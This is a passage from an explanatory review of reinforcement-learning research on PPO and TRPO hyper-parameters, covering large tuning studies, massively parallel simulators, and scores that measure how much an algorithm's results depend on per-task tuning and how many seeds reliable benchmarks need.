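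BPPO scored 1,322 on Hopper and 1,099 on Humanoid, a large improvement over both. It clips the square root of the probability ratio, so with $\epsilon$ = 0.2 the ratio can range from 0.64 to 1.44 before it is clipped, instead of 0.8 to 1.2. Part of its gain could therefore come from the wider range, which ordinary PPO could also use. The two studies used different versions of the tasks, so their scores are only roughly comparable. But TRPO+ had reached 1,030 on Humanoid six years earlier with the old step rule, so most of BPPO's lead there may be due to poorly performing baselines.

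## Which settings matter most in on-policy training: Andrychowicz et al. 2021

TRPO and PPO are *on-policy* algorithms, which means that they learn only from data the current policy gathered and discard it after each update. DDPG and SAC, which reuse old experience, are off-policy. Engstrom and colleagues tested only four of PPO's code details separately. Andrychowicz and colleagues at Google varied more than 50 design choices in on-policy training, from the learning rate to the way the code fills its minibatches, and trained over 250,000 agents. They released the study in 2020, and Andrychowicz, Stanczyk and colleagues (2021) published the conference version as *What Matters for On-Policy Deep Actor-Critic Methods?*

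All the agents ran in one program, with every choice available as an option, so differences in score between settings can't come from differences between codebases. With the options set as in the Baselines version of PPO, the agent scored about as well as the PPO paper had reported. The tasks were Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Humanoid and Ant.

### Drawing related settings together

Drawing all the settings at random failed because hardly any agent learned. If each of 50 settings had a 5% chance of taking a value that prevents learning, only 8% of configurations would avoid all such values. Andrychowicz and colleagues instead sorted the settings into eight groups whose members they expected to interact. For each group and task, they drew 2,000 or 4,000 random configurations within the group and kept all other settings at a base configuration close to PPO's defaults. They included the learning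 rate in every group because they suspected it interacts with many other settings.

Each configuration ran with three seeds, for 1 million steps on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d and 2 million on Ant and Humanoid. A run's score was its average return over all of training, and a configuration's score was the median score of its three runs.

To judge one value of a setting, say $\gamma=0.99$, Andrychowicz et al. reported the 95th percentile of the scores of all configurations with that value. The best of 20 random configurations lands at about the 95th percentile on average, so this score estimates what an experimenter would get by fixing $\gamma$ at 0.99 and tuning the rest of the group with 20 tries. They also counted how often each value appeared among the best 5% of all configurations. Because values were drawn uniformly, each value of a setting with four options should appear in about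 a quarter of those configurations by chance, and a value that appears in half of them probably helps.

Varying settings together captures interactions that one-at-a-time tests miss. Henderson and colleagues tested PPO's 400-and-300 network only at the default learning rate, and its performance collapsed. Andrychowicz et al. tested every network width with learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.001. Suppose a wide network works only at 0.00003. About a quarter of its configurations have that rate, so its 95th percentile is the cutoff for the best fifth of those, and poor results at the other three rates don't lower it.

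The design still misses interactions between settings in different groups, except those with the learning rate. The base configuration also included choices that the study later advised against, such as a shared network for the policy and the value function and an initial standard deviation of 1 for the actions. Most groups of settings were therefore tested on a version of PPO that was not very good.

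### Which group to tune depends on the task

The table gives the 99th percentile of the scores in each group, which is roughly what a search of 100 configurations would find.

| Group of settings | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Humanoid | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy objective | 2,290 | 1,363 | 1,621 | 2,611 | 869 |
| Networks and initial policy | 3,138 | 3,031 | 1,582 | 3,202 | 934 |
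| Normalization and clipping | 2,662 | 2,465 | 1,809 | 3,100 | 2,031 |
| Advantage estimation | 2,781 | 2,631 | 2,001 | 3,013 | 1,697 |
| Batch, minibatches, epochs | 2,907 | 2,665 | 2,060 | 3,014 | 1,844 |
| $\gamma$ and time steps | 2,220 | 1,423 | 2,204 | 2,769 | 974 |
| Optimizer | 2,699 | 1,520 | 1,826 | 2,976 | 1,079 |
| Regularization | 2,956 | 2,413 | 1,812 | 3,071 | 1,016 |

These figures are only a rough guide, since they depend on how many bad values each group contained. But with 100 tries, tuning the networks gave the best result on HalfCheetah and one of the worst on Walker2d. Walker2d needed changes to normalization, advantage estimation or batch handling, probably because of the base configuration. It normalized the value network's targets, which lowered scores on Walker2d. It also ran 256 copies of the simulator at once, and only tuning the advantage or batch group could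 reduce that number. An experimenter who tuned only PPO's networks on Walker2d would have reported less than half the score that other settings could reach.

### The individual settings

| Setting | Values tried | What worked | Did it hold on all five tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate (Adam) | 0.00003 to 0.003 | 0.0003 | yes |
| $\gamma$ | 0.95 to 0.999 | 0.99 | a reasonable start on all, but worth tuning for each |
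| $\lambda$ | 0.8 to 0.99 | 0.9 | yes, with modest gains from tuning |
| Clipping threshold $\epsilon$ | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.2 or 0.3 | reasonable on all, but 0.1 or 0.5 did better on some |
| Epochs | 1, 3, 10 | more than one | they call repeated passes crucial |
| Batch size | 512 to 4,096 | no single value | large effect, so they advise tuning it |
| Minibatch size | 64 to 256 | any | larger ones did no apparent harm |
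| Policy network width | 16 to 512 units | depends on the task | no |
| Value network width | 16 to 512 units | wide | yes, no apparent downside |
| Hidden layers | 1 to 8 | 2 | yes, for both networks |
| Initial standard deviation of actions | 0.1 to 2 | 0.5 | all except Hopper, which preferred more |

Andrychowicz and colleagues use "batch size" for the minibatch and "iteration size" for the batch, which can mislead readers of the original paper.

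The most surprising result was that shrinking the initial weights of the policy's last layer, as the official PPO code does with its 0.01 scale, raised the score on Humanoid by 66%. The spread of the untrained policy's actions mattered too. The program clips actions to the range from −1 to 1. With a standard deviation of 1, about 32% of the first actions fall outside that range, and with 0.5 only about 5% do. Apart from the last layer, the initialization scheme made little difference, and only two of the seven schemes looked worse. Engstrom and colleagues had found that orthogonal initialization with layer scaling helped PPO, and most of that gain probably came from the scaling.

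The results for network size were less clear. On HalfCheetah, the best policy networks had 16 to 32 units per layer, while the best value networks had 256. Papers that use 64 units per layer for both networks may therefore handicap PPO on one task and not on another. Separate policy and value networks performed better than a shared network on four of the five tasks.

Tanh units did best and ReLU units worst. On HalfCheetah, Henderson and colleagues had found ReLU better in the policy network but worse in PPO's value network. Andrychowicz et al. used the same activation in both networks, so they could measure only the combined effect.

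Rescaling the inputs was crucial on every task except Hopper. Rescaling the value network's targets was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, helped slightly on Hopper and Ant, and significantly hurt performance on Walker2d. Andrychowicz and colleagues weren't sure why, but suspected that it changes how fast the value network learns.

Correcting the official code's error at time limits made no difference, which contradicts the survey for economists, where the loss was 20 to 40%. With $\gamma=0.99$, the error mostly affects roughly the last 100 of an episode's 1,000 steps, so a small effect is plausible. The result could differ on tasks with short episodes.

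Andrychowicz et al. compared PPO's clipped policy objective with five alternatives, including the plain policy gradient. PPO was best on four tasks and among the best on HalfCheetah. When each objective's own hyper-parameters were tuned, PPO still did best on Ant and Humanoid. But the other settings came from PPO's defaults, which probably favoured it, and TRPO was not among the alternatives. The study can therefore guide PPO tuning but can't settle whether PPO is better than TRPO.

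### How far the advice carries

All five tasks simulate walking or running robots that earn reward at every step, so the advice may not hold for games, manipulation or tasks with rare rewards. The runs were also short, and the scoring favoured settings that learn quickly, so a smaller step size that performs best after 50 million steps would score poorly.

Using only three seeds per configuration is less of a problem here than in an ordinary comparison, because the conclusions about each value rest on hundreds of configurations. With four values of $\gamma$ and 2,000 draws, each value gets about 500 configurations and 1,500 runs per task. The top 5% is less reliable because it contains lucky configurations as well as good ones. The median of three runs still varies about two-thirds as much as a single run, so a value that makes results more erratic can appear more often in the top 5% without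 being better on average.

Rao, Aljalbout and colleagues (2020) reached partly different conclusions in *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice*, which ran ten seeds on each of six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Input normalization clearly improved TRPO on the harder tasks, as in the Google study, but it made the off-policy algorithms SAC and TD3 (a refinement of DDPG) worse. A benchmark that normalizes inputs for every algorithm in order to be fair therefore helps TRPO and hurts SAC and TD3.

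The disagreement is about advantage normalization, which rescales the advantages to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It hardly mattered in the Google study, but Rao and colleagues found that on some tasks PPO learned nothing without both advantage normalization and a falling learning rate. To find out why, they measured the KL divergence of the updates. The falling learning rate lowered the average but left occasional spikes, which advantage normalization removed. The base configuration in the Google study already lowered the learning rate to zero, and the experiment on advantage normalization tried four starting rates, so an agent without normalization could still do well with a lower rate. That may explain the difference, though the tasks also differed.

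### The learning rate and the size of an update

Andrychowicz et al. (2021) call a learning rate of 0.0003 a safe default. In *When Learning Rates Go Wrong*, Fernández-Hernández, Dolz and colleagues (2026) trained PPO on three small tasks with discrete actions (CartPole, LunarLander and a grid world), using 13 learning rates from about 0.00003 to 0.03 and ten seeds for each. Training was slow at low rates and collapsed at high rates, while intermediate rates gave the best returns.

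Andrychowicz et al. also fixed a set of states before training and recorded which hidden units were active on each one. A unit scores 1 if it is active on exactly half of the states and 0 if it is always or never active. A unit active on 30% of them scores $1-2\,|0.3-0.5|=0.6$. High learning rates pushed the scores of many value-network units towards 0 early in training, usually before the return fell. The best runs combined a high average score in the policy network with a moderate one in the value network, and this pattern was already visible after 10% of training.

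This suggests a way to prune a search using little compute. Fernández-Hernández and colleagues counted a run as successful if its final return was in the top fifth for its task, and tried to predict success at the 10% mark. A rule that combined the early return with the unit scores kept 11 of the 390 runs, of which 9 succeeded. A rule based on early return alone kept 26, of which 11 succeeded. However, the combined rule also discarded about 89% of the successful runs. When the rules had to keep more than a quarter of the successes, the unit scores alone still did better than early return, but the combination did not. The networks were small and the other settings stayed fixed, so the experiment can't show how the best learning rate shifts with the clipping threshold or the number of epochs.

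Bouftini and Benzaouia (2026), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Suffices for On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, argue that PPO's hyper-parameters are hard to tune separately because they jointly determine how far each update moves the policy. They instead use a single threshold to stop each update early. On the DeepMind Control Suite, PPO with this rule outperformed earlier policy gradient methods, and they conclude that many published gains over PPO came from weak PPO baselines.

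A table in *Optimize Wider, Not Deeper* (2026) shows how such a baseline can arise. It compares PPO with a new method, CAPO, over three seeds and a million steps, for different values of the KL divergence at which PPO stops an update. A threshold of 0 presumably means no early stopping.

| Task | PPO, 0 | PPO, 0.02 | PPO, 0.04 | PPO, 0.08 | CAPO, all four thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,475 | 2,922 | 2,166 | 1,355 | 1,967 to 2,361 |
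| Walker2d | 664 | 3,281 | 1,204 | 1,454 | 3,345 to 3,680 |
| Ant | 295 | 2,142 | 823 | 406 | 1,851 or more |

With no early stopping, CAPO beats PPO by a wide margin on all three tasks. With a threshold of 0.02, PPO has the higher average on HalfCheetah and nearly ties on Walker2d. CAPO's advantage is that it works at every threshold. The sevenfold range on Ant seems at odds with the finding of Andrychowicz and colleagues that extra limits on the KL divergence rarely helped. They suspected that PPO's clipping and a careful initial policy had made such limits redundant, so the limits may matter only when the rest of the configuration lets updates grow too large.

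### Thousands of simulators at once

Most of the studies so far collected data from one or a few robots. GPU simulators can now run thousands of copies of a task in parallel, and PPO is the usual algorithm for training in them. A batch then has two dimensions, the number of copies and the number of steps each copy takes between updates.

Andrychowicz and colleagues found that increasing the number of parallel copies of the environment from 64 to 256 sharply lowered the score on some tasks. They set the batch size independently of the number of copies, so more copies meant a shorter stretch of experience from each. A batch of 2,048 steps from 256 copies contains only 8 consecutive steps per copy. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.95$, the full advantage estimate for the first of those steps would give 61% of its weight to temporal-difference errors beyond the eighth, so the algorithm has to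 rely on the value network's predictions instead.

On Atari games the result was the opposite. Mayor and colleagues found that, for a batch of 1,024 steps, 128 copies of the game with 8 steps each beat 8 copies with 128 steps each. The more varied data was also safer to reuse. Raising the number of epochs from 4 to 8 lowered PPO's score, but doubling the number of copies fully made up the loss. The reversal could be due to the difference in tasks, or to their much longer runs, which gave the value network more time to become accurate.

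Another possible cause is the way the copies restart. Bharthulwar, Tao and Su (2025), in *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, point out that copies that start together stay together unless episodes end early. Each batch then covers only one stretch of the episode, moving from the opening steps to the later ones until all the copies restart. In their small test tasks, ordinary PPO got worse as episodes became longer relative to the stretch each batch covers, because it forgot the early part while training on the later ones. Starting the copies at different points in the episode fixed this and also improved speed and final performance on difficult simulated robot tasks.

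HalfCheetah episodes never end early, so 256 copies that start together would need 125 updates to finish one 1,000-step episode, and a million steps would cover fewer than four episodes per copy. Synchronised restarts may therefore cause part of the harm that the Google study attributes to short stretches. Bharthulwar and colleagues also note that some simulators already stagger restarts although the accompanying papers don't mention it, so this is another code-level detail that can differ between two supposedly identical PPO baselines.

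The results change again when the batch grows with the number of environment copies. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, treat each batch of data and the training on it as one big, noisy step. If that step is too large for the amount of data, the policy bounces around a good solution without settling, and the return stops improving. Clipping and the number of epochs control the size of the step, while the number of copies affects both its size and its noise.

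The tests used 512 simulated robot bodies and ran for up to 10 billion steps. When the policy could change too much between batches, the return levelled off early, and none of five learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.003 fixed this. Tightening the limit on policy change then made the agent start improving again, which is good evidence that neither the network nor the data was holding it back. Engstrom and colleagues had recovered much of the benefit of clipping with a smaller learning rate, so the two settings can partly replace each other in some conditions, but apparently not in these.

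The best step size also shrank as the training budget grew from 100 million to 10 billion steps. Large step sizes performed best in short runs but then stopped improving, while small ones improved slowly for longer. A configuration that performed best after 1 or 2 million steps, as in the Google study, may therefore be a poor choice for a run a thousand times longer.

Beukman and colleagues compared three ways to use the extra data from running more copies: larger minibatches, larger minibatches with a higher learning rate, and more minibatches of the same size. Between 64 and 16,384 copies, adding minibatches while keeping their size and the learning rate fixed worked most reliably. For the largest runs, on the physics puzzles of a benchmark called Kinetix, they also enlarged the minibatches as a compromise to save time. With the standard setup of about 2,000 copies, performance levelled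 off before 10 billion steps and then got worse, while with a million copies it kept improving up to a trillion steps. The million-copy run took 128 graphics processors, so few researchers could repeat it.

Beukman and colleagues also reran a published comparison between PPO and SAPG, a newer method for parallel simulation, on five robot-hand and robot-arm tasks. The original experiment used 24,576 parallel copies of the simulation and minibatches of 98,304 steps, six times the default for several of these tasks. When they restored the minibatch size to 16,384 and changed nothing else, both methods improved considerably and SAPG's lead over PPO narrowed.

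## Scoring an algorithm by how much tuning it needs

SAPG's lead over PPO shrank when Beukman and colleagues corrected one minibatch setting, so part of that lead had come from tuning. Papers usually report the score of the best configuration but not the work of finding it, so readers can't tell how much of a lead comes from tuning. That work has grown as algorithms have gained hyper-parameters. Adkins and colleagues counted 3 in the Q-learning algorithm of 1989, 16 in DQN, 24 in PPO and 41 in DreamerV3, a recent algorithm that learns a model of its task. These counts exclude the size and shape of the networks.

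Researchers have proposed several scores that account for tuning, and an invented example shows how they differ. Algorithms A and B each have three configurations, and an experimenter has tested all of them on two tasks, with results on a common scale.

| Configuration | A, task 1 | A, task 2 | A, mean | B, task 1 | B, task 2 | B, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.725 |
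| 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the experimenter picks the best configuration for each task separately, A averages 0.9 and B averages 0.75. If each algorithm has to use one configuration for both tasks, A gets at most 0.6 and B gets 0.725. A user who picks a configuration at random can expect about 0.58 from A and 0.68 from B. Someone who can run a search on every task should prefer A, and someone with a new task and no time to tune should prefer B.

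### A random configuration for every run

Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, asked which algorithms do well on many tasks with little or no tuning for each. They use an extreme case to criticise the usual practice of tuning for each task. If an algorithm counted every weight of its policy as a hyper-parameter, a hyper-parameter search could find a good policy, and the algorithm would look excellent without learning anything. Ordinary tuning has a milder form of this problem, since a search that finds how far to move the policy on a particular task has learned something about that task. The usual confidence interval also does not account for the chance that a second search would have picked a different configuration.

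Jordan and colleagues propose evaluating only *complete* algorithms, which need no input except basic facts about the task, such as the number of possible actions. A complete algorithm must include its own way of choosing hyper-parameters. For existing algorithms, they set a range for each hyper-parameter and drew a new random configuration for every run. The average over runs is then the expected score of a single random configuration, and every bad draw lowers it. A complete algorithm may also contain a tuner, if the tuner stays within the run's time limit and passes nothing on to the next run.

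Dabney's 2014 doctoral thesis had suggested a related score, a weighted average over all the tries in a search. But repeating a search of 50 tries takes 50 runs and yields only one measurement, whereas every run of a complete algorithm yields a measurement.

To compare scores across tasks, Jordan and colleagues convert each one to a *performance percentile*. If a run of PPO beats 70% of the runs of Sarsa, an older algorithm that learns $Q$ values, its score relative to Sarsa on that task is 0.7. The overall score depends on the reference algorithm and on the weight of each task, and they set both with a two-player game. One player picks an algorithm to maximize the score, and the other picks a task and a reference algorithm to minimize it. The weights come from the equilibrium of this game, so an algorithm can't rank higher just because the benchmark contains many tasks that suit it.

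The comparison covered 11 algorithms on 15 small tasks, with 10,000 runs of each algorithm on each task. Versions of Sarsa and Q-learning that set their step size automatically came first, with scores of 0.46 and 0.44. PPO came last with 0.05, but the 95% intervals of the nine algorithms below the top two overlap, so PPO could rank anywhere from third to eleventh. All the algorithms came close to the best possible performance with a good configuration. They differed mainly in how often a random configuration worked and how often it made learning diverge.

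This is weak evidence about PPO on robots. On the tasks with continuous states, every algorithm used a linear function of fixed features instead of a neural network. PPO's score also depends on the ranges for the random draws, and ranges closer to its usual defaults would probably have raised it. But the method can show where users lack the knowledge to run an algorithm well. A natural-gradient algorithm, a relative of TRPO, scored 0.052, while a simpler ordinary-gradient algorithm scored 0.079. Jordan and colleagues attribute the gap partly to nobody knowing how to set the natural-gradient algorithm's three step sizes, though the intervals are too wide to be sure the difference is real.

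### One configuration for all tasks

Few people run an algorithm with random settings. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning*, ask instead whether any single configuration works on every task. (An earlier version of the paper called the method the Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark.)

The experimenter first runs every configuration on every task a few times, perhaps three, then replaces each score with the share of all runs on that task, from any algorithm or configuration, that scored lower. The experimenter averages these shares over the tasks, picks the configuration with the highest average, trains it many more times on each task, and reports only these last runs.

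To test the procedure, Patterson and colleagues trained four algorithms on six small tasks, 250 times with every configuration. DQN and DeepQ learn $Q$ values with neural networks, while QLearning and ESARSA use simpler fixed features. The researchers then simulated 10,000 papers by drawing random samples from these runs, and counted how often a paper would rank the four algorithms wrongly.

Tuning each algorithm separately for each task often led to the wrong ranking. With three runs per configuration, 47% of the simulated papers got the order wrong on Acrobot and 54% on Cliff World, a grid task with a dangerous edge. With 30 runs, the figures were still 22% and 14%. When each algorithm used one configuration for all tasks, with three runs per configuration in the search and 250 in the final test, all 10,000 simulated papers got the overall order right.

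Ranking the algorithms was easier for the single-configuration papers, because they compared them on six tasks together and had 250 final runs on each. Their rankings on individual tasks were much less consistent. The method's better results did not come from more computing power, since it used 1,762 processor hours, while tuning per task with ten runs used 2,208. That per-task tuning ranked the algorithms wrongly on Acrobot 31% of the time.

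Tuning per task can also hide a failure. DeepQ looked reliable when tuned separately for each task, but its best single configuration did worse than random actions on both Cliff World and Lunar Lander.

Tuning on only some of the tasks saves computing time, but it made the conclusions unstable in the earlier version of the paper. In the later version, only about 40% of the simulated papers that tuned on two tasks with three runs per configuration ranked the algorithms correctly. Even tuning on four tasks with 100 runs didn't reliably separate QLearning from ESARSA, and it saved no computing time, because the extra runs take more than the two missing tasks would.

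Patterson and colleagues also applied the method to a disputed detail of DDPG, the noise it uses to explore. In the original algorithm each noise value resembles the previous one, while later versions draw each value independently. The researchers tried 36 configurations on 28 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite with three runs each, then trained the best ones 30 times per task. The two kinds of noise performed about equally well overall, and the original kind was better on only 10 of the 28 tasks.

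Patterson and colleagues concede that a lab with a large budget can still game the procedure by tuning its own method in several rounds, with new hyper-parameter ranges each time, and competing methods in only one.

### Sensitivity as a number

Adkins and colleagues wanted to know how much of an algorithm's reported performance comes from tuning it separately for each task. They start from $\hat p(e,h)$, the average return over training on task $e$ with configuration $h$, averaged over many seeds. The normalised score is

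$$\Gamma(e,h)=\frac{\hat p(e,h)-p_5(e)}{p_{95}(e)-p_5(e)},$$

where $p_5(e)$ and $p_{95}(e)$ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of all the performances they observed on that task. If these are 100 and 900, a configuration that averages 500 scores 0.5. The very best configurations can score above 1 and the worst below 0.

The *hyper-parameter sensitivity* of an algorithm is

$$\Phi=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\max_h\Gamma(e,h)\;-\;\max_h\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\Gamma(e,h),$$

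where $E$ is the set of tasks. The first term is the mean score when the experimenter tunes for each task, and the second is the mean score of the best single configuration. $\Phi$ is never negative, because someone tuning for each task could always choose that single configuration every time.

In the invented example, A has $\Phi=0.9-0.6=0.3$ and B has $\Phi=0.75-0.725=0.025$. A scores higher when both are tuned per task, but a third of its score depends on that tuning. Without it, B scores higher because its score barely drops.

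Two algorithms can have the same $\Phi$ when one needs a single learning rate adjusted for each task and the other needs a dozen interacting settings adjusted. Adkins and colleagues therefore add the *effective hyper-parameter dimensionality*, the smallest number of hyper-parameters an experimenter must tune per task to come close to the fully tuned score. If $h^*$ is the best single configuration and $h^e$ the configuration for task $e$, it is

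$$d=\min_{\{h^e\}}\ \#\{\,i: h^e_i\neq h^*_i\ \text{for some } e\,\}\quad\text{such that}\quad \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e}\Gamma(e,h^e)\ \ge\ 0.95\cdot\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e}\max_h\Gamma(e,h).$$

The 95% threshold is a convention that users can change. For B, 95% of the tuned score is 0.7125, and the best single configuration scores 0.725, so $d=0$. For A, the target is 0.855, but the best single configuration reaches 0.6. If A's three configurations differ only in learning rate, tuning that one hyper-parameter is enough to reach the target, so $d=1$.

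### Advantage normalization in PPO

One argument for rescaling PPO's advantages, inputs or value targets is that update sizes then depend less on the scale of a task's rewards, so the same learning rate should suit more tasks. Adkins and colleagues tested whether these changes make PPO easier to tune.

The study compared plain PPO with six variants, three of which rescale the advantages. One uses the common minibatch rescaling from the official PPO code. A second, taken from DreamerV3, divides by the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns. The third adds a floor to that divisor so that a small gap can't make the rescaled advantages too large. The other three variants change the value targets or the inputs.

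For each variant, they tried five values of four hyper-parameters, giving 625 configurations: the learning rates of the policy and value networks, $\lambda$, and the weight of a bonus for keeping the policy random. They trained each configuration 200 times on each of five robot tasks in the Brax simulator. Across all variants, this took over 4.3 million runs of 3 million steps each and about 4.5 years of GPU time.

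All three forms of advantage normalization raised both the tuned score and the sensitivity $\Phi$. The score rose more than $\Phi$ with the minibatch version, but less than $\Phi$ with the two percentile versions. Since the score of the best single configuration is the tuned score minus $\Phi$, the percentile versions must have lowered it. They beat plain PPO when the experimenter tuned for each task but lost to it with one configuration for all five tasks, as A does against B.

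None of the six variants both raised the score and lowered $\Phi$. Compressing the value targets with a logarithm lowered the score, possibly because rewards on these five tasks did not differ enough in size for it to help. Normalizing the inputs may have reduced $\Phi$ slightly, but the intervals are too wide to tell.

The average gains from advantage normalization hide differences between tasks. For each variant, Adkins and colleagues list one configuration per task, apparently the best one. The table shows that configuration's average return over training.

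| Task | Plain PPO | Minibatch version | Percentile version | Percentile version with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 39.0 | 37.0 | 34.6 | 35.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,312 | 2,369 | 2,221 | 2,216 |
| Hopper | 1,003 | 1,006 | 1,005 | 1,004 |
| Swimmer | 33.4 | 41.1 | 35.3 | 41.2 |
| Walker2d | 761 | 825 | 847 | 832 |

All three forms lowered the return on Ant, and the two percentile versions also lowered it on HalfCheetah. The improvement comes almost entirely from Swimmer and Walker2d. Even so, when Adkins and colleagues left out each task in turn, the variants mostly kept their positions relative to plain PPO.

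For plain PPO, the most useful single hyper-parameter to tune per task was $\lambda$, whose best value was 0.5 on HalfCheetah and 0.9 on Hopper. For the percentile versions, it was the value network's learning rate. Some variants reached the full score with three of the four hyper-parameters tuned, while others kept improving up to the fourth. The ranking of plain PPO and the percentile version also changed with the number of hyper-parameters tuned.

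The grid is coarse, however. The learning rates are a factor of ten apart, so the usual 0.0003 is missing, and $\lambda$ stops at 0.9, just below the usual 0.95. Plain PPO's best $\lambda$ was 0.9, the highest value tested, on three of the five tasks. Adkins and colleagues also dropped any configuration that diverged in more than 10% of its runs, and averaged the other configurations over only the runs that did not diverge. These averages therefore leave out failures that a user could encounter in a single run.

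### What the scores depend on

Adding easy tasks makes an algorithm look less sensitive. If A and B were also tested on a third task where every configuration scored 0.9, A's $\Phi$ would drop from 0.3 to 0.2. Percentile normalization partly counteracts this by stretching small differences on easy tasks. Even so, the measured sensitivity applies only to the chosen tasks.

$\Phi$ also depends on which hyper-parameter values the experimenter tries. If the experimenter had tried a fourth configuration of A that scored 0.8 on both tasks, $\Phi$ would have been 0.1. A coarse grid can therefore overstate sensitivity by skipping a good compromise, as may have happened with PPO. An algorithm with only one permitted configuration has a $\Phi$ of zero. Measures based on the spread of scores, on which TRPO did well on the robot arm, depend on the values tried in a different way, since every bad configuration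 widens the spread.

Normalization uses percentiles of all the runs together, so each algorithm's score depends on which other algorithms are in the experiment. Adding a strong new algorithm can raise $p_{95}$ on one task, which shrinks the differences between the older algorithms' normalized scores on that task and gives it less influence on their $\Phi$.

An algorithm that does badly with every configuration also looks robust. One that scores 0.1 on every task whatever its settings has a $\Phi$ of zero. Steckelmacher, Plisnier and colleagues (2019) ran into this problem with an earlier measure in *Sample-Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Off-Policy Critics*, which introduced an algorithm called BDPI. They trained each algorithm with over 2,000 random configurations for 800 episodes of LunarLander, and added up the rewards. Their score is the average difference in total reward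 between random pairs of configurations $a$ and $b$,

$$S=\frac{\sum_{a,b} w(a,b)\,|R_a-R_b|}{\sum_{a,b} w(a,b)},\qquad w(a,b)=\frac{1}{\text{distance between } a \text{ and } b},$$

so pairs with similar settings count for more. A high $S$ means that a small change in the settings can change the reward a lot.

| Algorithm | Sensitivity $S$ |
|---|---|
| DQN with prioritized replay | 930 |
| BDPI | 1,167 |
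| DQN | 1,326 |
| A2C | 2,369 |
| PPO | 2,452 |
| ACKTR | 5,815 |

The DQN variant at the top of the table looks more robust than BDPI only because the DQN algorithms did equally badly in every configuration, as Steckelmacher and colleagues point out. 35% of BDPI's configurations beat the best configuration of any other algorithm. The measure has other weaknesses. It uses unnormalised rewards, so the rewards of an algorithm that learns a lot have more room to vary. The distance between two configurations also depends on the units of the hyper-parameters and on how many there are. Finally, 800 episodes is short for an on-policy algorithm such as PPO.

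Adkins and colleagues avoid the problem by plotting $\Phi$ against the tuned score instead of ranking algorithms by $\Phi$ alone. An algorithm that fails everywhere then appears in the corner for low sensitivity and low performance.

Vandergrift and colleagues object that a hyper-parameter search discards its bad runs. This objection applies to both $\Phi$ and the single-configuration benchmark, because neither includes the search in an algorithm's score. It applies less to Jordan and colleagues' complete algorithms, which have no trial runs before the scored ones.

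### Which settings dominate

A user cannot tell from a sensitivity score alone which hyper-parameters to tune. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, from September 2026, is the largest study of this question. It trained 162,864 policies on 114 data sets, using nearly a million GPU hours, and covers ten algorithms that learn from recorded data by reinforcement learning or imitation. It does not include TRPO or PPO, so its findings apply to on-policy training only by analogy.

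For each algorithm and data set, the study computed the rank correlation $\rho_h$ between the value of each hyper-parameter $h$ and the score. A hyper-parameter's share of the total sensitivity is $|\rho_h|$ divided by the sum of the absolute correlations for all the hyper-parameters. Usually one to three hyper-parameters dominated. For VQ-BeT, an imitation method with 12 tuned hyper-parameters, the top three had a median share of 74.5%, against 25% if all 12 had mattered equally.

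But the most important settings changed with the data set. On Atari games, the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm. On continuous control, the most important setting was the discount factor for one algorithm, the number of hidden units for another and the strength of a penalty on the policy for a third. Tuning only the learning rate would have missed the main source of variation for all three.

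The rank correlation detects only hyper-parameters whose effect on the score runs in one direction. If a learning rate works best in the middle of its range and equally badly at both ends, its correlation with the score is close to zero. PPO's learning rate showed roughly this pattern in Fernández-Hernández and colleagues' experiments. The study found the same leading hyper-parameters after trimming the runs at the edges of the ranges, but that does not rule out a peak in the middle. The study's shares probably understate the importance of some learning rates.

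Scores varied more across hyper-parameter configurations than across seeds in 92% of the 731 combinations of algorithm and data set, and in 83% with outliers removed. Among the best quarter of configurations, the two kinds of variation were about equal. Running more seeds therefore can't make up for a poor search, but it is needed to tell the good configurations apart.

The study also tested whether a single configuration works on tasks not used to choose it, which is a harder test than the one Patterson and colleagues used. For six algorithms, it took the best 10% of trials on each training task and used the median value of each hyper-parameter as a new default. On 25 held-out tasks, the library defaults had an interquartile mean of 0.47, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the policy that produced the data. The new defaults reached 0.70 and full tuning reached 0.93, so half of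 the benefit of tuning carried over to new tasks without further tuning. The remaining 0.23 gap is comparable to a $\Phi$, although the median configuration need not be the best single one.

The choice of tasks still affected which algorithm won. In random subsets of 10 of the 57 continuous-control data sets, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first about a quarter of the time. With subsets of 20, this happened 15% of the time.

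### The cost of doing it properly

All of these methods need many runs. In 2020, Jordan and colleagues recommended 1,000 to 10,000 runs of each algorithm on each task. In their experiments, the most cautious confidence intervals detected only a third of the pairwise differences between algorithms, even with 10,000 runs. The bootstrap detected 74% of them with 100 runs, but its 95% intervals failed in 8.4% of the simulated experiments instead of the intended 5%.

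Four years later, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argued in *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* that rigorous benchmarks often need too much computation to be practical. They trained eight algorithms on 14 classic tasks about 334,000 times each and treated the results as the truth. They then drew small samples from these runs, each standing in for a published experiment, and checked whether the bootstrap intervals were reliable. With equal weights for all tasks, the intervals were reliable only with about 100 seeds or more per algorithm and task. With weights from the two-player game, they were reliable with fewer seeds but so wide that they rarely separated the algorithms. Finding the best algorithm could take 1,000 seeds or more unless it clearly won on every task.

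Using 100 seeds instead of the usual five or fewer would take at least 20 times as much computation. The figures come from small tasks, and robots could need more or fewer seeds, since the number depends mostly on how close the algorithms are in performance. In these experiments, adding tasks reduced the uncertainty, while adding similar algorithms made it harder to identify the best one.

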